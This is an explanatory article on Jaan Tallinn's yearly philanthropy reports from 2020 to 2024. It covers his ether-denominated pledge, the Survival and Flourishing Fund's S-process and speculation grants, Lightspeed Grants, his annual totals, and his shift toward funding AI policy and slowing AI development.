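# Jaan Tallinn's yearly reports on his giving, 2020–2024

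## The 2020 pledge and how the money is given

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, and one of the largest individual funders of work on existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most of that work concerns advanced AI. *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes him as a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, and a former investor in and director of the AI company DeepMind. It also lists him as a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk.

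In 2020 Tallinn promised to give away at least a certain amount every year for five years, and to report on it. He publishes his policies and a list of donations on a page of his own site, jaan.info. Each spring from 2021 to 2025, he also announced the previous year's result in a post of a few sentences on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people who work on AI risk write. The series began with *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, in which he told the forum that he had made "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024".

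### The pledge

Tallinn set the commitment in ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network, and not in dollars:

yearly minimum = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether in that year

In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so Tallinn owed 20,000 × $718.11, or about $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) gives the lowest price in 2024 as $2,100, so he owed $42 million for that year, almost three times as much as for 2021.

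Tallinn probably chose the lowest price because of what he owns. Kahn reported in *Fortune* that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency (*He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, 2020). Promising a fixed number of dollars would have been risky, because after a crash he would have had to part with far more coins to keep the promise. A promise in ether removes that risk but leaves open which day's price to use. If the pledge had used the price on 31 December, he could have sold coins at low prices in March and ended up well short after the price tripled by Christmas.

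The year's lowest price rules this out. On whatever day he sells, the price is at or above the minimum, so 20,000 ether always covers the pledge and usually far fewer will do. At $3,000 a coin, for instance, fewer than 5,000 ether would have met the minimum for 2021. The bill can also only shrink as the year goes on, since a new low reduces it and a new high changes nothing. (All this assumes that he holds the ether.)

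The recipients bear the risk instead. One bad week for ether in an otherwise good year lowers the minimum for the whole year, and if the price had fallen to $100 for a day, Tallinn would have owed only $2 million. The minimum therefore falls quickly when his fortune shrinks and rises slowly when it grows, and charities could not have planned much around it.

The full wording of the pledge is on jaan.info. The terms above come from Tallinn's LessWrong posts, which cover only the five-year span, the formula and the unit he counts in. In his posts on 2021 and 2024, he doesn't say which exchange's price he uses, whether a momentary dip counts as the lowest price, or what he would have done if he had fallen short one year.

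### What counts as a grant

Tallinn measures his giving in endpoint grants, meaning money that reaches an organisation or person who will use it rather than an intermediary who will pass it on. His posts don't define the term, but he made its meaning fairly clear in his report on 2021. He warned that $1.9 million of that year's figure had gone to organisations that re-grant, and that some of this probably did not belong in the total.

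Suppose Tallinn gives $500,000 to a re-granter such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which then divides all of it among ten researchers. Adding up all the transfers gives $1 million, although Tallinn gave only $500,000. Counting only the last transfer in each chain gives the correct total. It also keeps a donor from taking credit for money that sits in a charitable account for years before anyone can use it.

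The drawback is that the donor has to find out what each re-granter did with the money. For 2021, Tallinn did not separate this money out, reasoning that he was far enough above his minimum that the difference didn't matter. He also excludes running costs from the count. For 2024, he listed $2.0 million for administration and philanthropic software in addition to his endpoint grants.

### From BERI to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

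In the years before the pledge, much of Tallinn's giving went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch co-founded. BERI made grants from his donations, mostly to organisations and sometimes to individuals. It then announced that it would hand this work over to other charities, with Critch overseeing the move.

The main successor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's programme of grants to organisations. That money had originally come from Tallinn, so it is a small example of the double counting that endpoint grants avoid.

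SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organises people to evaluate them and passes their recommendations to donors, who decide what to pay. It does, however, keep a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity where donors give up ownership of their money but can advise where it should go. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, handles some other grants, including some to for-profit firms. Tallinn has been SFF's main donor throughout but not always its only one. The Future of Life Institute took part in the round of late 2023, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz in that of 2026, so the total for an SFF round may include other donors' money.

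### The S-process

SFF turns opinions into dollar amounts by a method it calls the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). It gave its fullest account of the method when it announced the results of the late 2023 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Six recommenders, the people who evaluate applications, took part in that round.

Each recommender reads applications, talks to some of the applicants, and then gives every applicant a marginal value function. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant has already received. In the earlier rounds, three settings determined the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between those two points. The recommenders then meet, vote on which disagreements to discuss, debate them, and revise their curves until the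 last meeting ends.

The funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person's judgement direct the next dollar. The curve starts high for a recommender he trusts a great deal and falls with each dollar that person directs.

The software then allocates the money in small steps, typically $1,000 at a time. At each step it picks the recommender the funder currently values most and gives the money to the applicant that recommender currently values most. The values on both curves then drop slightly before the next step.

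In this invented example, a funder has $60,000, which the software hands out in steps of $10,000. There are two recommenders, A and B, and two applicants, a laboratory and a journal. The table gives the value each person puts on each successive $10,000. Money from either recommender counts towards the amount an applicant has already received.

| Invented values | A on the lab | A on the journal | B on the lab | B on the journal | Funder on A | Funder on B |
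|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The funder's two columns determine the order of turns. A takes the first two turns (10 and 8), followed by B (7), A (6), B (5) and A (4), which uses up the $60,000. A spends all four turns on the laboratory. Even on the last turn, A values the laboratory at 4 and the journal, which by then has $20,000, at only 3. B spends both turns on the journal. The laboratory gets $40,000 and the journal gets $20,000.

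The laboratory gets the larger share even though B thinks it is worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this. Its method favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everybody finds acceptable, and SFF warns readers not to take the results as the group's average opinion. A recommender who objects strongly to a grant can have it marked as controversial in the published list, but cannot veto it.

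The funder's trust matters just as much. If he swaps his two columns, so that B starts at 10 and A at 7, B gets four turns and A gets two. The result reverses to $20,000 for the laboratory and $40,000 for the journal, even though no recommender has changed their mind.

Applicants who can make a case for a large budget also do better under these curves. A thinks the laboratory could use $50,000 at most, so its fourth $10,000 scores 4. If the laboratory had persuaded A that it could use $100,000, with the same value for the first dollar and a straight line down to zero, the fourth $10,000 would have scored 7. Recommenders who notice this problem can bend the curve to correct for it.

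After the simulation produces its table of amounts, the funder can still change them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which Tallinn was the sole funder and could adjust the final amounts himself. He may also make grants that the process did not endorse. The S-process is therefore best understood as structured advice to Tallinn, who remains responsible for the result.

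### Speculation grants

SFF's rounds take months, so it offers speculation grants to applicants who cannot wait. One person, called a speculator, can approve such a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request. SFF later sets the grant against the outcome of the round.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined when the programme was new. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) told his readers that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities more or less as he saw fit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes the grants that speculators suggest, so speculators never hold the money, and their budgets are entries in a spreadsheet. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* put the initial budgets at about $4 million in total. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* reports that by February 2025 about 40 speculators had budgets totalling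 about $20 million, all of it from Tallinn. By then, a speculation grant had also become the only way for an applicant to be guaranteed a place in the next round.

SFF subtracts any speculation grants an applicant has already received from the amount recommended in the round, and recommends paying the difference. If the grants exceed that amount, the applicant keeps them and gets nothing more. Both cases occurred in late 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had received $250,000 and the round's recommendation was $410,000, so SFF recommended a further $160,000. SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had received $885,000 and the round's recommendation was $48,000, so it got no further payment.

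SFF adjusts speculators' budgets after each round to give them a reason to choose well, through what it calls impact futures. The recommenders judge how much good each speculation grant did compared with the best dollar in the round. Tallinn decides how much to put back into the budgets in total, and the software divides that sum in proportion to the judgements. In SFF's own example, a speculator with $200,000 recommends a $50,000 grant, which leaves $150,000. The recommenders value the grant at $33,000, and Tallinn puts back three times the total assessed value of all the grants. The speculator therefore receives $99,000, which brings the budget to $249,000.

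A commenter on *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that this arrangement could encourage speculators to approve harmful grants. If an impact future can never settle below zero, a speculator who wants a bigger budget should approve a grant that does harm on average but has a one-in-ten chance of looking better than all the others combined. The arithmetic seems to support this worry. The software divides a fixed sum in proportion, so one spectacular success would take most of it, and SFF's published formula contains no explicit penalty for a grant that turns out to be harmful. The incentive is weaker, though, because speculators have reputations to protect and the budgets are not their own money.

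### Lightspeed Grants and direct gifts

In 2023 Tallinn was also the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme meant to be faster than SFF. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* says that Lightcone Infrastructure runs the programme and that there will be about five evaluators, chosen together with the funders. In a comment on that post, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone called the programme "a kind of spinoff of the SFF". He also wanted it to create competition between ways of distributing money for Tallinn and other donors.

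The recommended amounts ranged from $1,000 to $493,000, and many were for individual researchers. A commenter on *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?* recalled that decisions came much later than the organisers had promised. Lightspeed also used the S-process, which the commenter thought was an odd choice for a fast programme.

Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had similar applicants in late 2023, so SFF waited for Lightspeed's grant amounts and entered them into its own simulation to avoid paying for the same thing twice. It then published both sets of grants together at Tallinn's request. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million of the $21.29 million that SFF expected donors to distribute in connection with that round.

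Some of the money does not depend on an application round. SFF's Initiative Committee, made up of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, makes grants without waiting for proposals, according to the copy of SFF's homepage in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. Tallinn also makes grants on his own. In 2023 he awarded $1 million to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the S-process had finished. The process later produced a recommendation of $223,000.

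Kahn found in company filings that Tallinn had given 350 ether in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020 to Faculty, a London AI firm in which he was already an investor. The coins were worth about $750,000 in total at the time. Tallinn explained that if he had sold them first, he would have owed capital gains tax and the gift would have been smaller.

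## What each report said, 2020 to 2024

Tallinn reported giving about $143 million over the five years of the pledge, against minimums totaling about $102 million. By his own figures, he met the minimum every year, though only narrowly in some.

| Year | Report posted | Lowest price of ether | Yearly minimum | Endpoint grants | Grants ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 27 April 2021 | not given | about $2M | $4.3M | about 2 |
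| 2021 | 28 April 2022 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M | 1.53 |
| 2022 | 14 May 2023 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $22.9M | 1.15 |
| 2023 | 20 May 2024 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $43.2M | 1.82 |
| 2024 | 23 April 2025 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M | 1.21 |
| All five | | | about $102M | $143.4M | about 1.4 |

The grants column leaves out running costs for 2022 to 2024, when Tallinn reported them separately. For 2020 and 2021 he gave a single figure for each year and didn't say whether it included running costs. His headline totals add up to $144.3 million instead, because those for 2022 ($23 million) and 2023 ($44 million) include some costs.

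Two thirds of the money came in the last two years. The ratio shows no such trend, since the minimum was rising too.

### 2020 and 2021

The report on 2020 was the least detailed of the five. Tallinn had made $4.3 million of endpoint grants, mostly through SFF's rounds, which was about twice his minimum. He didn't state the minimum or the price of ether, but half of $4.3 million is 20,000 times roughly $108, so ether's lowest price that year must have been around $100.

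His total for 2021 was $22 million, about five times as much. The minimum grew even faster, roughly sevenfold.

This time he added some caveats. The total included $1.9 million that might not all belong there, which had gone to four re-granters: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, Impetus Grants (which makes fast grants for ageing research) and "PPF", presumably the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that accepts donations on behalf of other projects. Without any of that money, the total would be $20.1 million, still $5.7 million above the minimum.

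Tallinn also mentioned an "ongoing substantial charitable project" that he had left out of the 2021 figures, without naming it or giving its size. He thought he might report it retroactively the next year or in 2024. He considered this likely if the price of ether held, because the S-process alone couldn't handle such an amount.

The pledge helps explain his remark about the price. Ether was trading at a little under $3,000 when he wrote. If it had stayed there all year, his minimum for 2022 would have been nearly $60 million, far more than SFF's rounds were distributing, and the project could have helped make up the difference. But ether fell below $1,000, and his minimum came to $19.9 million. He met it and didn't mention the project.

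He didn't mention it in his posts on 2023 or 2024 either. He may have included it in a later year's total without saying so. If he never counted it, the five-year total understates what he gave.

### 2022

Tallinn came closest to his minimum in 2022. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*, he reported giving $23 million, or $22.9 million after administrative costs, which was about $3 million above the minimum. If he had needed to subtract another $1.9 million for re-granters, he would still have exceeded it by about $1.1 million. He did not mention re-granters this time. He told a reader that he had just spent several days writing code to combine and clean up his donation data.

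SFF ran two rounds that year with Tallinn as the only funder. It recommended about $8.6 million in grants in the first and $9.5 million in the second, for a total of $18.1 million, or about four fifths of his total for the year. The comparison is approximate because SFF warned that some grants might fall through and others might appear later, and grants it recommended late in 2022 may not have reached the recipients until 2023.

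The largest recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) was $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI systems do what people intend. Lightcone Infrastructure came next with $1 million. In the first half of the year, the fund had recommended $1,274,000 for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $908,000 for Alpenglow Group, the company behind the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, received recommendations in both rounds, totaling $1,050,000.

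These five organisations received about a third of the $18.1 million. The rest went to a long, mixed list of recipients. Some of the larger amounts went to organisations that had little to do with AI, including 1Day Sooner ($500,000), which represents volunteers in medical trials, Pronatalist.org ($482,000) and the Center for Election Science ($437,000), which promotes voting reform. One recommender publicly objected to a $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center, but the grant stayed on the list.

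The smallest recommendations in the first round were $5,000 each for four charities, including a cave exploration society and a foundation for a school in Maine. All four had already received speculation grants of between $10,000 and $30,000, so the recommendations made no difference to them. Before the two rounds ended, speculators had approved about $1.4 million for applicants.

### 2023 and Lightspeed Grants

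Tallinn's giving almost doubled in 2023, while the minimum rose by less than $4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2024) reported $44 million, or $43.2 million without software development and administration. The lower figure exceeded the $23.8 million minimum by $19.4 million, his widest margin in dollars.

His wording also changed slightly, from saying that he had made the grants in the first three reports to saying that his donations had "funded" them in the last two. The new wording fits a count that includes grants other organisations made with his money, but he didn't explain the change and it may not be significant.

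The donation list on jaan.info is in order of date and had no way to sort it, so a reader who posts as Diziet picked out the ten largest donations of 2023 and put them in a comment under Tallinn's post:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2,800,000 | General support |
| Alignment Research Center | $1,846,000 | Its team for testing AI models |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $1,733,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
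| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | General support |
| Manifold for Charity | $1,241,000 | Manifold Markets |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $1,159,000 | General support |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $1,000,000 | Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $1,000,000 | Max Tegmark's research group |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | General support |
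| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | General support |

The ten donations total about $14.0 million, a third of the year's giving. Diziet ranked single donations, so an organisation that received several smaller ones could be missing from the list. Some recipients hosted someone else's work. The Center for Applied Rationality, for example, received the money for Lightcone.

The largest gift and the one to Carnegie Mellon, $3.8 million in total, went to cooperative AI, a fairly small field that studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The Center on Long-Term Risk works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Manifold Markets runs a site where people bet on future events, mostly with play money.

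Several of these organisations had received smaller recommendations in SFF's 2022 rounds. Lightcone went from $1 million that year to $1.7 million in 2023, Manifold from $343,000 to $1.2 million, and the food charity from $427,000 to just under $1.2 million. The three increases total only about $2.4 million, while Tallinn's overall giving rose by $20.3 million.

Lightspeed Grants probably accounts for much more of the rise. It launched in 2023 and recommended $9.62 million in grants, nearly half of the increase. Tallinn may not have paid all of that in 2023, however, because Lightspeed split many grants into two instalments and earlier speculation grants had already covered part of some. Other funders may also have contributed, although SFF lists the grants under his name.

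Lightspeed told rejected applicants that about 600 people and organisations had asked for some $150 million, when it had originally planned to distribute $5 million. It ended up recommending almost twice that amount, or about 6% of what applicants had requested.

Its largest grants, as listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, included $493,000 for Orthogonal and about $473,000 for FAR AI, which both do AI safety research. A project on AI safety litigation received $404,200, and Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, received about $402,000.

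The Future of Life Institute funded about $1.5 million of the $21.29 million in SFF's combined list for late 2023, which leaves about $19.7 million from Tallinn, a little under half of his giving for the year. Only two of Diziet's ten largest donations match entries in that list, the $1 million for Tegmark's group and the gift to the Center for AI Safety, which combines $893,000 from SFF's round with $16,154 from Lightspeed. The other eight presumably came from an earlier round or from Tallinn directly.

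Lightspeed did not become a regular channel. One of its organisers later wrote in *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?* that funding the programme's own operations had been one of the main obstacles, and that a lawsuit from FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, had not helped either. The organiser was interested in reviving the programme but unsure that the work was sustainable.

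### 2024

In his last report under the pledge, Tallinn reported giving $51 million for 2024. He wrote that this "comfortably" exceeded his minimum of $42 million. The $9 million margin was the second largest of the five years, but the ratio of giving to minimum, 1.21, was the second lowest. His giving had not kept pace with the minimum, which had risen by 76% in a year.

The headline figures of $44 million for 2023 and $51 million for 2024 suggest that he gave 16% more, but they measure different things. The $44 million includes administration and software, while the $51 million leaves out $2.0 million of such costs. There are two ways to put the years on the same basis:

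| | 2023 | 2024 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint grants only | $43.2M | $51M | 18% |
| Grants plus administration and software | $44M | $53M | 20% |

The amount in the first row is the better measure of what reached recipients, and it rose by $7.8 million. Costs more than doubled, from roughly $0.8 million in 2023 (Tallinn rounded that year's total) to $2.0 million in 2024, but were still less than 4% of the combined amount in 2024. He didn't itemise the software, which may well have included the application that runs the S-process, since SFF was still developing it.

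Tallinn named no recipients in the post and referred readers to his website. One commenter thanked him for helping the AI Futures Project get started. The project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years.

### Giving after the pledge

Tallinn's giving in 2024 completed the pledge, but he wrote in that year's report that his philanthropy would continue. He had already made more than $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025, not counting delayed grants from 2024, and had pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. A reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his money, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. He had no such plan, and replied that his timelines were very uncertain and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't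 obvious what he should spend it on.

The round was much larger than the $10 million Tallinn had promised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated that it would recommend between $10 million and $20 million, but it recommended $34.33 million, all from Tallinn. Speculation grants that exceeded the final recommendations added another $0.59 million.

The largest amount, $2,035,000, was for the AI Futures Project. The AI Policy Institute, which polls the American public about AI, came next with $1,635,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, followed with $1,607,000. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from making dangerous pathogens, had $1,500,000. Lightcone was again among the largest recipients, with $1,311,000.

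About $9.7 million of this money was in matching pledges, which were new that year and might not be paid in full. Tallinn promises to pay these grants only as other donors give to the same organisation, at a set ratio and up to a limit. At a ratio of 3, for example, he adds three dollars for every dollar from others.

Matching pledges made up $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 total. At a matching ratio of 1, MIRI would have had to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere to collect the full amount. If it had raised nothing, it would have received only $215,000.

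Organisations could choose whether to accept such terms. Those that did scored better in the S-process because the software accounted for the outside money they would need to attract. Tallinn called the scheme an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, since competition for SFF's funds had become "ridiculously" intense.

Without any matching donations, the round would still have distributed about $25.2 million if none of the other grants fell through. Adding the first quarter's $4 million would not give a reliable total for 2025, because SFF had already paid out more than $6 million of the round as speculation grants, and Tallinn may have counted some of those in his first-quarter figure.

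Tallinn does not appear to have published a report on 2025, which would have settled the matter. In February 2026, the newest overview on his LessWrong page was the one for 2024. He had never posted a report before late April, so the 2025 report was not yet late, but none seems to have appeared since. His promise to report had covered only the five years of the pledge.

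## How his stated priorities changed

Tallinn's yearly posts list totals but give almost no reasons for his donations. He explained his aims mostly in interviews and short replies to readers. Between 2018 and 2026, his stated aim changed from building a varied field of researchers to slowing AI down, and finally to halting the training of new models.

### Building up a field, 2018 to 2022

At a conference in San Francisco in 2018, Tallinn said his strategy was to cultivate "diversity in the ecosystem". When smart people who shared his concerns wanted to work on existential risk, he gave them seed money, and if they stayed and became productive, he gave them more. Over about ten years he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects this way. He had started to increase his giving in 2017, partly because he doubted that the human economy would survive the arrival of human-level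 AI and saw no point in accumulating money that might become meaningless.

His views on the danger had become more varied too. He checked arguments about AI for bugs, as a programmer would, and gave some credence to any in which he found none. He had begun with a single worry, taken from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI system in a laboratory might start improving itself and become impossible to turn off. By 2018 he also took seriously a messier future in which AI systems become better planners than people. Being unsure which danger was real gave him a good reason to fund several kinds of work.

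Tallinn ranked AI first and synthetic biology a close second. He thought engineered organisms were cheaper and easier to use for destruction, but that people could at least use their intelligence to control them, which might not work against AI.

The organisations he preferred were "almost entirely nonprofits". He argued from computer science that anything pursuing two targets at once will not do best on either, so a company has to trade the good of the world against profit. He was particularly sceptical of companies that planned to do fundamental AI research and turn it into a commercial advantage, which he said "almost never works". Three years later he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, a company with that same plan.

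In a comment on his report on 2020, a reader asked whether Tallinn had lost interest in research on ageing, since he had once supported the Longevity Research Institute through SFF. Tallinn replied that he had always ranked longer human lives below "civilisation's life extension", his phrase for reducing existential risk. He was happy to fund both, especially as the two fields don't compete much for talent. He believed the institute had simply not applied to the more recent rounds. His later giving fits this answer. The 2025 round, for example, included $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, paid through a charity called Less Death.

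A reader of the report on 2021 noticed that Tallinn liked to fund altruistic software, and asked about open-source code. Such code might make civilisation more resilient, but people could also misuse it or train AI on it. Tallinn didn't take a side on open source, but replied that possible side effects are a problem for nearly everything people do to improve the far future, because such projects often aim at effects several causal steps away. A project whose first effects look good may end up doing harm. He later called this "sign uncertainty" and said that it comes up regularly in SFF's debates.

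### Slowing AI down, 2023 to 2025

Tallinn expressed the clearest change in his priorities in an April 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, and he described his philosophy as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care". He had hoped to steer AI companies towards safety as an investor, but he now said that "Plan A failed".

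Tallinn was disappointed that Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded had not signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company's policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading developers, but he was no longer sure anyone should be building models like theirs. He wanted governments to cap the computing power developers may use to train them.

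His replies to readers of the yearly reports reflected this change only a year later. In May 2024, under the report on 2023, a reader asked which kinds of training in clear thinking he would most like to fund, and suggested recommending fiction about clear thinking to people moving into policy work. Tallinn answered that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race". If that succeeded, there would be time for "more deliberate interventions", including the reader's idea, which he thought was clearly beneficial. He still supported the slower work of building a field, but ranked it below slowing the race.

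In the comments on his report on 2024, Jaan Tallinn said he had no plan for the rest of his fortune. A reader also asked why a European gave so much of his money in the United States. Tallinn replied that the main reason was the options available there, for investing as well as giving. He added that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so he found his collaborators in the Bay Area.

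### The policy list

Tallinn also published a page of priorities that included six proposals for restraining AI. The explanations below give each term's usual meaning in AI policy, and his proposals may differ in detail.

| Proposal | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Data centre certification | Large computing facilities need official approval, so that governments know who is able to train powerful models |
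| Speed limits | Caps on the computing power used to train or run a model |
| Liability laws | Developers pay for the harm their systems cause |
| Labelling requirements | Companies must disclose when people are dealing with AI or its output |
| Veto committees | A panel can block a planned training run |
| Global off-switch | Governments keep the means to shut down dangerous AI systems everywhere |

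The list fits what he told Semafor in 2023, since such a speed limit is close to the cap on computing power he had asked for. A donor can advance these measures only indirectly, by paying people to draft them, argue for them and win over the public.

One LessWrong reader thought the list was too weak. The reader argued that labels inform the public but put little pressure on companies, and that supposedly independent boards have repeatedly failed to restrain AI developers. The reader also considered certification, speed limits and the off-switch complicated and untested, so companies could go along with them and undermine them later. The reader had liked the liability proposal, but thought lobbying had since made such laws harder to pass, and argued that Tallinn would do better to fund local coalitions against the construction of huge data centres. Tallinn thanked the reader, admitted that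 the page was more than a year old and "in bad need of an update", and passed the criticism on to the people drafting a new version.

### Whether the grants followed

Policy and advocacy groups seem to have received a growing share of Tallinn's giving, in line with the change in his stated priorities, but the evidence is patchy.

Of the five large recipients described earlier from SFF's 2022 rounds, only Alpenglow worked mainly on policy. Its $908,000 was 5% of the year's recommendations. Tallinn called for limits on computing power in April 2023, but none of that year's ten largest donations went to an organisation that worked mainly on policy.

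In the 2025 round, by contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $10.2 million, or 30% of the total, for 18 organisations that work mainly on policy, governance or advocacy. They include the AI Policy Institute, a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation ($1,022,000), the Foundation for American Innovation ($777,000) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000). The share is about 40% if it includes the AI Futures Project and MIRI, which had by then largely moved from research to campaigning.

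Grants to some older favourites shrank between the 2022 rounds and 2025, from $427,000 to $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters and from $1,050,000 to $220,000 for the Topos Institute. But the think tank behind Alpenglow also received less, with $565,000, and 2025 falls outside the five years of the pledge. An outsider's spreadsheet sorts SFF's 2024 grants by cause, but a single year can't show a trend, so a rising share between 2020 and 2024 is plausible but not established.

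It is also hard to tell whose priorities the grants reflect, since both Tallinn and SFF's recommenders influence the amounts. A shift towards policy could come from him, from the recommenders, or from the mix of organisations that applied. His own priorities are clearest in the gifts he made outside the SFF process, such as $1 million to Max Tegmark's group for academic research rather than policy.

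Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's page of grants. He was answering a reader who had counted $41 million in SFF grants for 2024. That count is hard to reconcile with his statement, because his endpoint grants that year totaled $51 million. He may have meant a longer period or included money outside his endpoint total.

### The three tracks of 2025

For its 2025 round, SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three each, called Fairness and Freedom. Applicants could mark their proposals for either specialised track or both. All twelve recommenders could evaluate any applicant with an approved speculation grant.

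SFF also added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated thirteenth evaluator whose value curves were the average of the other twelve evaluators' curves. This counters the S-process's usual tendency to reward projects that one person loves. FAR AI, for instance, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated evaluator, more than from all three tracks together.

| | Recommenders | SFF's estimate | Recommended | Average per person |
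|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6M–$12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $1.8M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | not given | $3.58M | |

On average, a Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as a Fairness recommender. Because these amounts depend largely on how much Tallinn trusts each recommender, the gap probably reflects his own preferences in part. The Fairness recommenders may also have found fewer applicants they wanted to fund, or his final adjustments may have moved money between organisations.

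The track names are a poor guide to where the money went. Proposals aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million, and those aimed at both goals received $10.71 million. Even if all of this money came from the Freedom recommenders, they also sent more than $2 million to proposals that had not asked for their track.

Their largest recommendation was $1,561,000 for MIRI, which got $46,000 from the Main Track. Two Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI and presumably did not judge it, which may explain part of the difference. The Fairness recommenders supported groups such as the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000) and a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University ($170,000), neither of which got anything from the other two tracks.

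### Why he introduced matching pledges

SFF said it introduced matching pledges in 2025 to widen the range of funders in the field, encourage donors who were willing to give more, and make the organisations it supports sturdier and more independent.

Tallinn already had this worry in 2018, when he said he could not easily give BERI more money because his share of its funding would become too large, and that it would help if other donors joined him. By 2025, many organisations in the field relied on him. Some of them took most of their money that year as matching pledges, including Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation ($994,000 of $1,014,000), and the Centre for the Governance of AI ($696,000 of $756,000).

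This kind of pledge gives other donors a say, because Tallinn keeps most of the money if nobody else thinks the organisation is worth supporting. The higher the ratio, the less the pledge reduces dependence on him. At a ratio of 3, he still supplies three quarters of the new money.

### Investing in the companies he fears

Critics have long asked Tallinn why he invests in AI if he thinks it could kill everyone. He describes his policy roughly as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and notes that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have done much the same.

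Tallinn accepted part of the criticism. One investor who stays away from a company changes little, but a whole class of investors staying away might change a lot. He therefore called the objection fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. He was thinking of Wei Dai, a well-known LessWrong writer who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that people probably reason too differently for their choices to be linked in this way. Dai had declined for more ordinary reasons. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic, add to the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

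Tallinn's defence has three parts:

1. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found it elsewhere.
2. The richer he is, the more he gives away.
3. His giving matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

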